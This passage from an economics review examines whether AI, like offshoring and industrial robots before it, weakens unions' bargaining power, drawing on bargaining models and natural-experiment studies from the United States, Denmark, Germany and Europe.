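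This objection is strong against a general law about wages across a whole economy, but weaker against a claim about one union and one employer. Panagariya criticises Rodrik for analysing a single industry, because less-skilled workers can move between industries. He accepts that approach only for specialists tied to one industry, such as aeronautical engineers. Yet a union of garment workers bargains with garment firms, and how much it can win depends on the alternatives open to those firms. Evidence from workplaces is needed to show whether the threat of moving abroad has changed what unions win.

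### A model of the automation threat

In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, Leduc and Liu (2024) use a model of the whole economy to argue that the threat of replacement weakens workers in wage negotiations and holds down pay. In an earlier draft, *Robots or Workers?* (2020), a firm with an unfilled job learns each quarter what automating the job would cost. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a robot, which does the same work as a person, and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it looks for a worker, and if it finds one, the two split the surplus equally, as in the example above.

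The employer's outside option in this model is to keep the job open and perhaps automate it later. A higher chance of automating the job lowers the wage the firm will pay, but it also makes a vacancy worth more, so firms create more vacancies. Employment can therefore rise while workers lose bargaining power. Leduc and Liu offer this as an explanation for why American wages grew slowly after the 2008 financial crisis even as unemployment fell to historic lows.

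Researchers fitted a model with automation to American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. In the data, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuated about 40 times as much as wages. The model reproduces this, but in a version without automation the ratio fluctuates about 9 times as much as wages. Removing automation and halving workers' share of the surplus didn't have the same effect as automation. When firms began to value future profits more highly, they hired more in both versions, but wages rose slightly in the version where workers had a smaller share and fell in the one with automation.

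The difference arises because automation becomes more worthwhile in a boom. Workers normally gain power when labour is scarce, but in this model the threat of replacement grows at the same time. A lasting shortage of nurses, for example, is therefore less certain to protect their say over AI.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to the data that produced the ratio of 40, so matching that ratio doesn't independently confirm their explanation. The model also implies that robots produce about 24% of output, which seems too high for the period unless "robots" means automation of every kind. In the main version, firms automate only unfilled jobs. When Leduc and Liu let firms automate existing jobs instead, the model fitted the data much less well. The threat they describe therefore applies mainly to people looking for work, whereas most unions represent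 people who already have jobs. The model also doesn't include unions or any decision other than pay, although *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) reports that the threat lowers wages more where unions are stronger.

### Why a strike loses force

Unions get much of their power from withdrawing everybody's labour at once. A hospital can find an agency nurse to cover for one who quits, but it would struggle to find 300 on the same morning. AI threatens this advantage because an employer that can use software to do one person's work can often use it to do many people's. Even software that isn't good enough to replace workers permanently could undermine a strike by handling the urgent work until the strikers run short of money.

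In the example, an employer paying a wage of 70 earns 30 from each worker and nothing during a strike. If AI can do enough of the work to earn a net 50 per worker, the employer earns more during the strike than before it, while each striker loses 70 minus whatever they can earn elsewhere. Even at a wage of 45, the employer would normally earn 55 per worker, so a strike would cost it only 5. Marshall made the same point when he wrote that the "tyranny" a group like his plasterers could exercise is "tempered by the principle of substitution".

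Employers already use technology simpler than AI to replace strikers. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, studied union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. Amazon used its gig-work app to find replacements for strikers and told workers that a strike would have little impact because the company could reroute orders. At Boston University, replacements could use course data that strikers had left in the university's online teaching system. Reiber and colleagues support the unions, one of them took part in the Boston University campaign, and they chose not to consider employers' accounts. Their study is good evidence that these methods exist, but it doesn't measure how much the methods weaken a strike.

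In 2026, nearly 48,000 workers at the South Korean chipmaker Samsung Electronics planned an 18-day strike over bonuses, according to Xu Chao, writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A court ruled that a strike must not affect output, with fines of about 100 million won a day, but the union still won a large concession. The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) puts the bonus at about US$400,000 for some employees. When a company makes very large profits, the surplus can be big enough for workers to win a lot even if the employer's outside option is improving.

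Samsung then set a goal of running its chip plants without people by 2030. Xu interprets this as an attempt to take away the union's power to stop production, though Samsung also expects higher yields and efficiency. If Xu is right, the union's success gave the company another reason to try to replace its workers. The Straits Times reports that unions elsewhere in Korea have demanded protection against AI as well as a share of profits. They are in effect bargaining over replacement while they still have leverage.

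A strike can also lose force without AI. At Samsung Biologics, a drug manufacturer, about 400 workers began a partial strike in November 2026. Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike* that the risk of major disruption was fairly low because a court had ordered key operations to continue at normal levels. Software that kept the same operations running would weaken the union's bargaining position in much the same way, without needing a court's approval.

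### Offshoring and AI as threats

The prediction assumes that AI is a threat comparable to offshoring (moving work abroad, or buying from abroad what was made at home). Both threats improve the employer's outside option, but the differences between them affect how much each improves it.

Offshoring often has high fixed costs. A manufacturer may have to build a plant, find suppliers and arrange transport before it saves anything on wages. A dental practice or a town council could never do this, but either can subscribe to an AI service. AI strengthens the prediction because it lets many more employers threaten to replace workers. Installing AI can still be expensive, especially where an employer has to reorganise its records or rebuild a production line.

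An employer that has already paid to install AI has a stronger outside option. Suppose the net 50 from AI in the example is 65 in earnings minus 15 for installation. Once the employer has paid the 15, perhaps to use the system in another department, it can't get the money back, so its outside option rises to 65 and no wage would make the worker's job safe. A half-empty foreign plant would have the same effect. Workers therefore have more leverage before a purchase than after it, which helps explain why the unions at Kaiser wanted to be involved so early.

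An employer can also adopt AI faster than it can move production abroad. Opening a plant abroad takes months or years, during which a union can organise opposition, lobby politicians or wait for a contract to expire. Some AI tools can take over office tasks within weeks of a decision to buy them. Workers then have less time to respond, which also strengthens the prediction, but mainly for work done on a screen. Even Samsung, with its money and expertise, gave itself about four years to automate its chip plants.

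The effect of reversibility is harder to judge. A company that has closed a factory can't easily reopen it, because the machines are gone and the workers have found other jobs or moved away. An employer can switch off an AI system in a day, and if it has kept its staff, they can take the work back. That makes it easier for a union to win a trial period or a right to suspend a system that proves unsafe. It also makes the threat to replace workers more believable, because the employer risks less by trying. But once the employer has dismissed the people who knew the work, AI may be almost as hard to reverse as a factory closure.

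AI also exposes different jobs from those exposed by trade. Rodrik thought unskilled workers and most middle managers were vulnerable, while highly skilled workers and many professionals could take their skills wherever demand was greatest. AI threatens some of those professionals too. It can also do office work for governments, where American unions are strongest and offshoring was rarely possible, but it does little to replace the hands-on work of a nurse or a plasterer. The prediction is therefore stronger for office staff than the history of trade alone would suggest, but it doesn't apply to all workers.

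Offshoring can become a weaker threat as workers abroad gain power, because they can form unions, demand higher wages and refuse to do strikers' work. South Korea was a low-wage manufacturing country in the 1970s, and its chip workers can now win some of the largest bonuses in the world. An AI system will never ask for a raise or join a strike, which strengthens the prediction, but the people who make its hardware might do both. Xu notes that a full strike at Samsung would have seriously threatened the world's supply of memory chips, which data centres need to run. However, only a small number of workers in the supply chain have this power, and they may have no reason to use it on behalf of hospital clerks.

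An employer often needs its own staff to make AI work, because somebody has to explain how the job is really done, check the system's output and handle the cases it gets wrong. Companies that moved production abroad also relied on experienced employees to train their replacements, but the need may last longer with AI if the system or the work keeps changing. If staff can refuse to help, the employer has a reason to consult them. Of the differences that weaken the prediction, this is probably the most important. Their leverage depends on the employer not already having their knowledge. At Boston University, much of that knowledge was in the teaching system before the strike began.

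## Natural experiments on trade and offshoring

In theory, workers win less once their employer can do without them. To test this, economists need employers who gained an alternative to their workers for reasons unrelated to their unions. Otherwise cause and effect are hard to separate, because strong unions may drive production abroad, and an industry with many imports may already have been failing. Several recent studies therefore use natural experiments, in which an outside event hits some industries or regions much harder than others.

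### How the studies isolate the effect of imports

In the United States, the event was Congress's vote in October 2000 to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. Since 1980 China had faced the same low tariffs as most other trading partners, but Congress had to renew them every year, often in contentious votes. If a renewal had failed, tariffs would have jumped to the much higher rates for non-market economies. The 2000 vote hardly changed the tariffs importers paid, but it let companies build supply chains in China without risking a sudden increase.

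That risk had been larger in some industries than in others. Suppose, for example, that a failed vote would have raised the tariff on lamps from 4% to 44% and the tariff on paper from 2% to 12%. The gap between the two rates was 40 percentage points for lamps and 10 for paper, so the vote exposed lamp makers to far more new competition than paper makers. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott showed that Chinese imports grew fastest where the gap was largest. A 1930 tariff law set most of the high rates, so union strength in 2000 can't have influenced them.

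Other studies use China's exports to other rich countries, a method that David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson introduced in 2013 and Mahutga and colleagues later adapted. If sales of Chinese lamps rose in Germany, Japan and Australia as well as in the United States, the cause was probably that Chinese lamp factories had become more productive, not that American lamp makers had trouble with a union.

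Researchers can also use either method to measure a region's exposure. They average the exposure of its industries, giving more weight to those that employed more people before the imports arrived. A lamp-making town then counts as highly exposed, and so does everyone who works there, including hairdressers and nurses.

### Less to win and more to lose

Charles and colleagues rely mainly on the tariff vote in their study of American union elections. They compared a manufacturing industry at the 25th percentile of exposure, where the gap was 26 points, with one at the 75th percentile, where it was 38 points. From 2001 to 2007, the greater exposure reduced the number of elections by 11 to 21%, depending on which other factors they controlled for. The same comparison between local labour markets (areas where people commute to work) gave a reduction of 15 to 25%. Elections had followed similar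 paths in more and less exposed industries and regions until 2000 and diverged only after the vote, which makes it unlikely that the exposed industries were simply doing worse to begin with.

The regional estimate is less certain than the industry estimate. The 15% figure comes from the version with the most controls and isn't statistically significant. One of those controls is the share of local workers who had manufacturing jobs in 1990. Including it leaves only differences in the type of manufacturing to compare, which would be expected to reduce precision somewhat.

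To explain why imports would stop people from organising, Charles and colleagues model a worker who weighs what a union might win against what a campaign might cost. If p is the chance of keeping the job after organising, the worker goes ahead only when:

p × (union wage − current wage) − (1 − p) × (current wage − wage after losing the job) − cost of organising > 0

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, expects $23 with a union and would earn $14 elsewhere after losing the job. Organising takes effort worth 50 cents an hour, and the worker has an 80% chance of keeping the job. The expected gain from organising is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 − 0.5 = 0.7, or 70 cents an hour, so a campaign is worthwhile. If imports hurt the worker's employer, so that a union could win only $22, the expected gain falls to −10 cents. It also falls to −10 cents if the employer is doing fine but imports have closed other factories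 in town, lowering the wage available elsewhere to $10.

A hospital worker may therefore give up on forming a union because of competition that the hospital does not face. Union elections outside manufacturing became rarer in regions more exposed to that competition. Unemployment also rose in those regions, so workers who lost their jobs would have had a harder time finding new ones.

Charles and colleagues used summaries of union contracts signed between 1992 and 2007 to study what unions could win. In manufacturing, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure made the negotiated raise 18% smaller, which would reduce the average raise in these contracts from 3.6% to about 2.9%. The effect was smaller and only borderline significant when they weighted every contract equally, regardless of how many workers it covered. The surrounding region's exposure had a weaker effect on raises,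 which could be due to chance.

The fear of dismissal matters because American employers often fire union supporters. Federal law forbids this, but an employer that breaks the law only has to make up the worker's losses and pays no fine. Some states add protections. By 1999, courts in nine of the 48 mainland states let workers sue for damages if an employer had dismissed them in bad faith, and by 2019 sixteen states had laws against retaliation for reporting violations at work. Regional exposure to imports reduced union elections much less in states with such protections. These states may differ in other ways, and the laws counted in 2019 may not have existed when the imports arrived. Still, the finding suggests that law can protect workers' willingness to speak up even when the job market is weak. A nurse who objects to an AI triage system faces a similar risk of dismissal.

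The claim that imports explain nearly all of the acceleration in the decline of elections after 2000 rests on a comparison of percentages with different bases. If the trend of the 1990s had continued, there would have been 44% more elections between 2001 and 2008 than actually took place. Charles and colleagues compare this with an estimate that the tariff vote reduced the number of elections by at least 46%. But it takes an 85% increase to undo a 46% cut, so their estimate would explain the acceleration almost twice over and is probably too high. Still, the decline did not accelerate in the least exposed regions, which is hard to explain if imports played only a small part.

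Even the high estimate implies only a modest loss of members. The missing elections would have brought an estimated 272,000 to 438,000 people into unions over seven years, when about 8 million private-sector workers were union members.

### Union members outside the factories

Chinese imports may have slowed the fall in American union density. Ahlquist and Downey (2023), in *The Effects of Import Competition on Unionization*, calculate that these imports prevented 26% of the decline that would otherwise have occurred between 1990 and 2014. Downey told the American Economic Association in *Global trade and unionization* (2023) that the two first thought the result was "clearly a problem with the data and the methods". They reworked the analysis several times and kept getting the same answer.

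An earlier version, *Import Exposure and Unionization in the United States* (Ahlquist and Downey, 2019), describes each step. Within manufacturing, imports lowered union density by about 2 percentage points, a sixth of the fall over the period. The effect was small partly because the less unionised industries faced more of the new competition. Unionised manufacturers also tended to make better products, while Chinese factories at first sold cheaper ones, so the imports were not close substitutes for much of what union members made.

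Ahlquist and Downey compared states and found that a state one standard deviation more exposed than another lost 11% of its manufacturing jobs but gained 0.3 points of union density in the rest of its economy. The people who lost out on factory work were mostly not the ones who joined unions. Ahlquist and Downey used machine learning to identify people in 2014 who would probably have worked in a factory if they had lived in the same place in 1990. Many of them had no job or a low-paid, non-union service job.

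Their wives and children, however, took jobs in hospitals and schools, often leaving jobs in shops. Their employment in health and education rose by 30%. The new jobs paid better and were often already unionised. This happened only in states without "right-to-work" laws, which let workers benefit from a union contract without paying the union. In right-to-work states, hospital and school jobs were less unionised and did not pay better.

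The 26% amounts to 1.6 percentage points, which implies that density would have fallen by about 6.2 points, instead of about 4.6, without Chinese imports. Some of this difference comes from how density is measured. If a town has 10 union members among 100 workers and five non-union workers lose their jobs, density rises from 10% to 10.5%, although no union has gained members or bargaining power.

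Imports can reduce union elections and still raise union density, because elections count attempts to form new unions at private firms, while density measures membership in all unions. If a factory closes in a town with a unionised school and a non-union warehouse, a factory worker's wife might leave her shop job for one at the school and become a union member without any election. Warehouse workers who had planned a union campaign might drop it because they are more afraid of losing their jobs when there are few others in town. Charles and colleagues also used much smaller regions and ended their study period in 2007, but these differences aren't needed to reconcile the findings.

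If AI eliminated many office jobs, established unions in hospitals and schools might similarly gain members, while workers in non-union workplaces might find it harder to win any say over technology. Union membership figures would not show the second change.

### Danish workers who kept their jobs

The strongest evidence on threats comes from Denmark, where official records link each person to an employer and show who belongs to a union, because union dues are tax-deductible. In *Offshoring and the Decline of Unions*, Munch and Olney (2024) used these records to study manufacturing firms with at least 50 employees from 1999 to 2017. Union density across Danish manufacturing fell from 80.4% to 72.5% over that period, and about 85% of the fall happened inside firms that stayed in business. In the United States, by contrast, most of the decline came from job growth where there were no unions.

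Munch and Olney counted a firm as offshoring if it imported the same kind of goods that it made. A firm's decision to import might depend on its union, so they also measured how easily it could import. They identified the countries each firm bought from at the start and tracked how fast those countries' exports of the same goods grew to everywhere except Denmark. Suppose one Danish pump maker already bought some pumps from Poland and a rival bought some from Portugal. If Polish pump exports to the rest of the world grow quickly, the first firm can more credibly threaten to buy from Poland, regardless of its relations with its union, while the rival's position stays the same.

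Union density fell more at firms where this threat grew faster. Part of the effect came from changes in who worked there, but nearly 60% of it remained when Munch and Olney looked only at people who stayed with the same employer. Some of them left the union, and non-members may also have become less likely to join. The effect also persisted among people who stayed in the same occupation.

The pattern across jobs fits the idea of a threat. Technical sales representatives, who can do much of their work from anywhere, became less likely to be union members as the threat grew, but a doubling of the threat lowered their likelihood of membership by at most half a percentage point. That likelihood did not change for metalworkers who assemble structures on site. The effect was also about 60% larger where unions bargained with a single firm than under other arrangements. A firm can more easily use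 its own alternatives as leverage when it negotiates alone than in talks that cover an entire industry.

Joining a union raised a worker's hourly wage by about 1.5% on average, but members' wages also fell relative to those of non-members as the threat grew. A 10% rise in value added per worker raised union wages by about 1% at firms where the threat grew slowly, but by only about 0.2% at firms where it grew quickly. The 1% estimate is imprecise, but the difference between the two is statistically significant.

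Munch and Olney conclude that offshoring weakened unions in negotiations, so workers had less reason to pay for membership. In a later version with the same title, Choi, Munch and Olney (2026) say only that the findings are "consistent with" a weaker bargaining position. This more cautious wording seems better because the records contain wages and membership but not what either side said or threatened in negotiations.

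The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Munch and Olney estimate that offshoring explains about a quarter of the fall in union density inside firms, or 1.7 points out of 6.7. This assumes that all growth in offshoring had the same effect as the part due to foreign suppliers. They also directly estimate the effect of the threat of offshoring, which grew by about 80% over the period. By that estimate, the growth in the threat would have lowered density at these firms by only about 0.4 points. A quarter therefore looks like an upper estimate.

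It is also unclear how cheap the alternative has to be. Germany, Norway and Sweden were the main destinations of Danish offshoring, but Mahutga and colleagues found an effect only for imports from poorer countries. The Danish effect may have come mainly from firms that could turn to cheaper countries, which Munch and Olney did not test. Or any reliable alternative may strengthen an employer in negotiations, even if it saves little on wages. In that case, an AI system that costs nearly as much as the staff could still weaken their bargaining position.

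### German employers that left their agreements

Employers can also weaken unions by leaving a collective agreement. In Germany, an industry agreement generally binds only the companies that accept it. A company can leave by resigning from its employers' association, or by switching to a membership that offers the association's other services without the agreement. The share of German workplaces with a collective agreement fell from 58% in 1996 to 35% in 2008. Over the same years, imports from China and Eastern Europe rose from €42 billion to €182 billion, adjusted for inflation.

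Baumgarten and Lehwald (2019), in *Trade Exposure and the Decline in Collective Bargaining*, estimate that these imports explain about 19% of the decline in industry-wide agreements in manufacturing. Like Autor, Dorn and Hanson, they used other rich countries' trade to separate the effect of foreign supply from causes within Germany. New export opportunities had no effect on the agreements on average.

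Small and medium-sized plants were the most likely to leave their agreements. Baumgarten and Lehwald argue that less productive companies struggle most to pay union wages, and that workers accept an employer's exit more readily if the company might otherwise close or shrink. They also warn that companies can use globalisation as an excuse. The farm machinery maker Amazone said it wanted to be "better positioned for global competition" when it left its agreement in 2012, and they advise scepticism about such claims. Their study counts workplaces rather than workers. Because small plants employ few people, imports may explain less of the fall in the share of workers with an agreement than in the share of workplaces with one.

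By contrast, Baumgarten and Lehwald report that Carluccio and colleagues (2016) found no significant effect of imports on whether French companies signed their own agreements. These company agreements add to an industry agreement whose minimum rates a company can't escape. The French and German studies therefore cover different decisions, and comparing them can't prove that French law protected workers. But the comparison illustrates how much depends on the law, since a German company under pressure from imports could drop its industry's agreement and a French one could not.

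### What carries over to AI

Of all this evidence, the Danish study comes closest to the prediction about AI, because its workers kept their jobs and still lost ground. It supports the idea that employers gain from having an alternative as well as from using it. However, the alternative was a foreign supplier, and the threat of offshoring had no larger effect on people in routine jobs, which earlier machines could most easily take over. That makes it less likely that Munch and Olney mistook the effects of automation for those of offshoring, but it also means we can't learn from their results how a threat from machines would work.

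The evidence is much weaker for the claim that globalisation explains most of the decline in unions. Estimates of the share it explains in manufacturing range from a sixth to a quarter, and for the American workforce as a whole, Ahlquist and Downey find that Chinese imports slowed the decline. All these studies begin in the 1990s, so they can't show whether trade or politics did more damage to unions in the 1980s. However, Charles and colleagues cite work by Zachary Schaller, who found that in American industries with more import competition since the 1960s, union elections declined relative to other industries.

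Natural experiments may miss part of the effect of trade, because they only compare more exposed groups with less exposed ones. If news of factory closures made every union in a country more cautious, the comparison wouldn't pick it up. This could be one reason the natural experiments give much lower estimates than the four-fifths that Mahutga and colleagues obtained by comparing whole countries, though that figure is probably too high. The true share may lie in between, but the natural experiments give little reason to put it near four-fifths.

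This evidence supports a weaker form of the first two premises of the prediction about AI. Trade gave employers an alternative and weakened some unions, but how much depended on the product, the job, the level of bargaining and the law. Anyone who expects AI to have a much larger effect has to argue that it is a better substitute for workers than foreign suppliers were, or that it affects many more workers.

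These studies measured elections, members, agreements and pay, but not workers' say over technology. A union that settles for a smaller raise may also give up influence over new equipment, or it may accept the smaller raise to keep that influence. Charles and colleagues analysed only the raises in the contract summaries they used, but the summaries also list other terms, such as pensions and health care. If they include clauses on new technology, researchers could use the same tariff vote to find out whether unions under pressure from imports lost those too.

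## Natural experiments on industrial robots

Industrial robots are a closer precedent for AI than foreign suppliers, because they take over a worker's tasks in the worker's own factory. They are reprogrammable machines that move along at least three axes, such as the arms that weld car bodies. In *Blame the Robots?*, Haapanala, Parolin and Marx (2022) report an average of 2.5 robots per thousand workers in 18 European countries and the United States in 2018, up from 0.9 in 2002.

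Imports and robots often arrived together. *Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) describes how Japanese carmakers automated early and increased their market share from 11% in 1978 to 21% in 1980, which pushed American manufacturers to automate too. Unions mostly accepted lower pay and benefits to prevent closures and layoffs, rather than fighting the robots, and the savings helped employers pay for more robots.

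Researchers usually study the effect of robots on unions by comparing regions, as in the studies of trade. Comparing companies can mislead because, as Acemoglu et al. (2025) point out, companies with robots tend to be more productive to begin with and may grow at the expense of rivals without them. A company could therefore employ more union members after installing robots while its industry employed fewer.

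### Union density in European regions

Most European countries publish only national figures for union density, so Agnolin and colleagues first estimated it for each region. They used the European Social Survey, which asks people whether they belong to a union. For each of 15 West European countries, they calculated how likely a person was to be a member, given their sex, age, education, occupation, industry and region. They then used census data to count how many people of each type lived in each region.

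Suppose factory workers in a region have a 50% chance of being union members and shop workers have a 10% chance. If 30% of employees work in factories and 70% in shops, estimated union density is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22%. If the factory share falls to 20% and the shop share rises to 80%, estimated density falls to 18%, even though the chance of membership in each group hasn't changed.

The estimates account for 91 to 95% of the variation in the available official data on regional union density in Norway, Finland and Britain. But much of that variation is between regions that have always had strong unions and regions that haven't, so the close fit is a weaker test of whether the method captures changes over time.

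Agnolin and colleagues then measured each region's exposure to robots much as the trade studies measured exposure to imports:

regional exposure = sum over industries of (industry's earlier share of local jobs × new robots per worker in that industry nationally)

If carmakers employed 10% of a region's workers and added 20 robots per thousand workers, they would contribute 2 robots per thousand to the region's exposure. Because strong unions may lead companies to automate, the researchers isolated the part of this exposure that came from progress in computing. They combined the falling price of computers and the growing power of microchips with the share of each industry's work that robots could do. Better chips would raise exposure most in regions with many jobs suited to robots, whatever the local unions did.

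Between 2002 and 2018, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered a region's union density by 34.4% of a standard deviation, or about 0.18 percentage points. That is half of the density these countries lost in an average year. The effect is small in percentage points because one standard deviation of density is only about half a point after removing lasting differences between regions and everything that affected a whole country in a given year.

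The effect was less than half as large when the researchers didn't isolate the influence of computing. They suggest that companies may automate faster where unions are strong, in which case a simple comparison would understate the damage.

### Did robots weaken the unions that remained?

Agnolin and colleagues attribute the decline to a composition effect. Industries with more union members in 2002 went on to install more robots, and industries that installed more robots lost some of their share of employment. Jobs moved towards sectors such as logistics, where people often work alone or for subcontractors and are harder for unions to recruit. The researchers found no clear fall in union density within the industries that automated. In *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, published by IZA World of Labor, they write that workers are still interested in collective action, but modern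 employment makes it harder to organise.

They also cite research showing that European factories reduced their workforces mostly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff. Long-serving employees are more likely to be union members than new recruits, so union density inside a factory can remain stable even if workers have less reason to join.

But the method favours finding a composition effect. The main version uses a single trend in union membership for each country, so a region's estimated membership can fall behind its neighbours' almost only if its mix of workers changes. If robots led welders in one region to leave their union while welders elsewhere stayed, the estimates would barely show it. Agnolin and colleagues also tried a separate trend for each sector, which gave a slightly smaller regional effect of 28% of a standard deviation, and they report similar results within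 industries. These checks help, but a linear trend could still miss a change that followed the arrival of robots.

The result within industries is also imprecise. A one-standard-deviation increase in robots could have lowered union density within industries by about 1.1 points or raised it by nearly as much, and both figures are several times the regional effect. The study is good evidence that robots moved jobs away from unionised industries, but it doesn't rule out that they also weakened unions among the people who stayed. In the Danish study of offshoring, most of the effect was on people who stayed with the same employer.

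### Productive workers and pro-union votes

Balcázar argues that robots reduce workers' reasons to join a union. He studied 412 American congressional districts between 2004 and 2014, using the membership reports that unions must file with the Department of Labor. To separate the effect of robots from local conditions, he used the spread of robots through the same industries in five European countries that had automated earlier.

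Balcázar found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced union membership by 2.6%, or about 700 people per district, and lowered the unionisation rate by 0.07 percentage points. The 0.07 figure is too low because he had no reliable count of workers in each district, so he divided the district's union members by the workforce of the whole state. A district has roughly 300,000 workers, so losing 700 members would lower its unionisation rate by about 0.2 points.

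Even that is small. Balcázar compares his 0.07 points with a national decline of about 0.3 points a year, but adding one robot per thousand workers takes much longer than a year. In the countries that Haapanala and colleagues studied, it took about ten years. At that pace, robots would explain between 0.07 and 0.2 points of a decline of about 3 points over a decade.

His explanation starts with unions' tendency to narrow the pay gap between skilled and less-skilled workers. Suppose a technician earns $32 an hour under a union contract and could earn $30 without one. The factory then installs robots, which the technician programs and repairs. If this makes the technician worth $38 an hour to a non-union employer, while the union contract pays $34, the contract now costs the technician $4 an hour. The technician also gives up more income for each hour spent on meetings or strikes. The technician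 might therefore leave the union, which would lose one of the members the employer most needs.

Balcázar acknowledges that robots could have the opposite effect, because a strike by the people who keep them running would do more damage. He thinks the pay gap matters more. In support, he finds that robots lowered the unionisation rate more in districts where the share of college-educated workers had grown more between 1970 and 1990. If layoffs were the main cause, he would expect a larger effect where there were more unskilled workers.

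This evidence is suggestive, but a composition effect could explain much of it. Because the unionisation rate is measured against the state's workforce, it falls whenever a district loses union jobs, even if no worker has become less interested in unions. Balcázar adjusted for changes in employment and still found an effect on membership, but that adjustment doesn't account for workers who move from a unionised factory to a non-union warehouse, since they are employed in both cases. Districts with more graduates may simply have offered more non-union jobs to move to.

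Robots had no detectable effect on government employees' unions or on the number of workers on strike. The first result is reassuring because robots rarely do government work, so an effect there would have pointed to some other local problem. But for each additional robot per thousand workers, the number of private-sector workers involved in union contract negotiations fell by about 139 per district.

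Balcázar also looked at political influence, using the scores that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, gives members of Congress for how often they vote for its positions. He summarizes the effect of one more robot per thousand workers as making a pro-union vote about two percentage points less likely, but his detailed results range from 1.2 points with the main controls to 1.8 with the fullest set. He related votes directly to exposure based on European robots, because American robots could affect politics in many ways besides weakening unions. The estimates may still include those other effects, since a representative may change position because factory workers have lost their jobs, whether or not those workers were in a union. Still, if automation makes legislators less responsive to unions, workers could also lose influence over the laws that govern later technology.

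### Why another study finds no effect

Haapanala and colleagues conclude that robots and other automation of routine work don't explain the decline in union membership. They combined about 1.5 million survey responses from 19 countries between 2002 and 2018 and tested whether people were less likely to be union members in countries and years with more robots.

Their result conflicts with the other two less than their conclusion suggests. After adjusting for workers' characteristics and trade, they estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the chance of union membership by 1.1 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.1, which includes both zero and effects much larger than the one Balcázar found. The study has a huge number of responses but only one robot figure per country and year, at most 171 in all, so it would probably miss a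 modest effect.

Two choices by Haapanala and colleagues also make an effect harder to find. They didn't separate robots' influence on unions from unions' influence on robots, and they compared people within the same broad sector. If robots cause someone to move from a unionised car plant to a non-union delivery firm, that comparison removes part of the effect that Agnolin and colleagues measured. Without these adjustments, the estimated fall was larger, at 1.8 points, but still not statistically significant.

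Differences between countries probably matter less. The sample includes five formerly communist countries that Agnolin and colleagues left out, and union membership fell especially steeply in Central and Eastern Europe. If other causes drove that fall, they could obscure the effect of robots. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Balcázar found an effect within the United States, which is also in the sample.

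Haapanala and colleagues calculated what union membership would have been in 2018 if each country's workforce had kept the same mix of occupations, sectors, ages and education as in 2002. On average, membership would have fallen by 0.9 points more than it did. Changes in the workforce therefore slowed the decline, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Agnolin and colleagues that robots caused a decline by changing the mix of jobs.

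Both results can be right because they measure different things. Agnolin and colleagues estimated how robots changed some regions relative to others. Haapanala and colleagues added up every change in the workforce, including the growth of teaching and health care, whose professionals were more likely to be union members than machine operators were. Robots may have eliminated union jobs in car plants while hospitals hired more unionised nurses, much as American hospitals and schools gained union members in places exposed to Chinese imports. Some of the 0.9 points may also reflect an ageing workforce rather than changes in jobs, because older people are more likely to be union members.

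In *Machines Against Workers?*, Becher and Stegmueller studied 722 regional labour markets in the United States and found that the effect of robots on unionisation varied significantly among them. An average effect close to zero could therefore hide losses in some regions. In their model, the outcome depends on how unions bargain and mobilise workers, and on whether robots destroy more jobs than higher productivity creates.

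The same union can also respond differently as its strength changes. Haapanala and colleagues describe how, in the 1980s, the United Auto Workers got Ford and General Motors to guarantee retraining or other work at the company to workers who lost their jobs to automation. The union's demands have changed little since the 1960s, but it is now much less able to win them.

### The threat of a robot

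Most employers have no robots, but the possibility of automation could still weaken their workers' bargaining position, as in Leduc and Liu's model. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, looked for such an effect in German factories between 1997 and 2018. Byambasuren measures an employer's power over wages by comparing the wage with the revenue an additional worker brings in. In a perfectly competitive labour market, the two would be equal. Workers received 79 cents of each additional euro of revenue in the average factory and 89 cents in the median factory.

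Those figures describe all employers, whether or not they use robots. To find the effect of automation, Byambasuren compared regions with different exposure to robots in the car industry, using robots in six other European countries to isolate outside causes. In parts of East Germany where unions were weak, greater exposure increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs. Wages in the East are about 20% lower than in the West, but East Germans are often reluctant to move west, so many have few other employers to choose from.

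In manufacturing as a whole, robots had no significant effect on employment or wages for any of the three groups of workers studied. Only about 7% of German manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, and Byambasuren interprets the result for East Germany as the effect of a threat. Robots already in use could also explain part of that result. If a new robot lets each worker produce more and wages stay the same, the gap between output and pay widens without any threat.

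Employers' power over wages in German manufacturing fell after 1997, most sharply after the 2009 recession, while the number of robots grew, so robots didn't determine the overall trend either. Routine jobs are easy to automate, but the workers in them evidently weren't in the weakest position. They received a larger share of what they produced than other workers did, averaging 77%, compared with 62% for people in non-routine office and professional jobs.

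Arnoud found that wages in the United States were lower in jobs that machines could do, even where employers hadn't automated them, and that experience added less to pay in those jobs. He didn't compare employers before and after an outside event, and jobs that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad, which could explain the lower wages. His other main result, that the threat of automation lowers wages more where unions are strong, seems to contradict the German result.

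Bargaining theory suggests why both could be true. In the earlier example, workers who received half of the surplus earned 70, and an AI system worth 50 to the employer cut their wage to 45. If they had received only a fifth of the surplus, the same system would have cut their wage from 52 to 42. The workers with more bargaining power lose 25 rather than 10 because they started with a larger share of the surplus. A German industry agreement can prevent such a loss if it sets a minimum wage that an individual employer can't undercut, however good its alternatives. Strong bargaining power may therefore leave workers more exposed to the threat unless a binding agreement protects them.

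The threat of automation can even raise wages. Byambasuren describes research by Cavounidis and colleagues on American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, in the early twentieth century. As the arrival of motor trucks neared, young people avoided the job, so those who did enter it earned more. An employer that scares people away from a job before it can automate the work may run short of staff.

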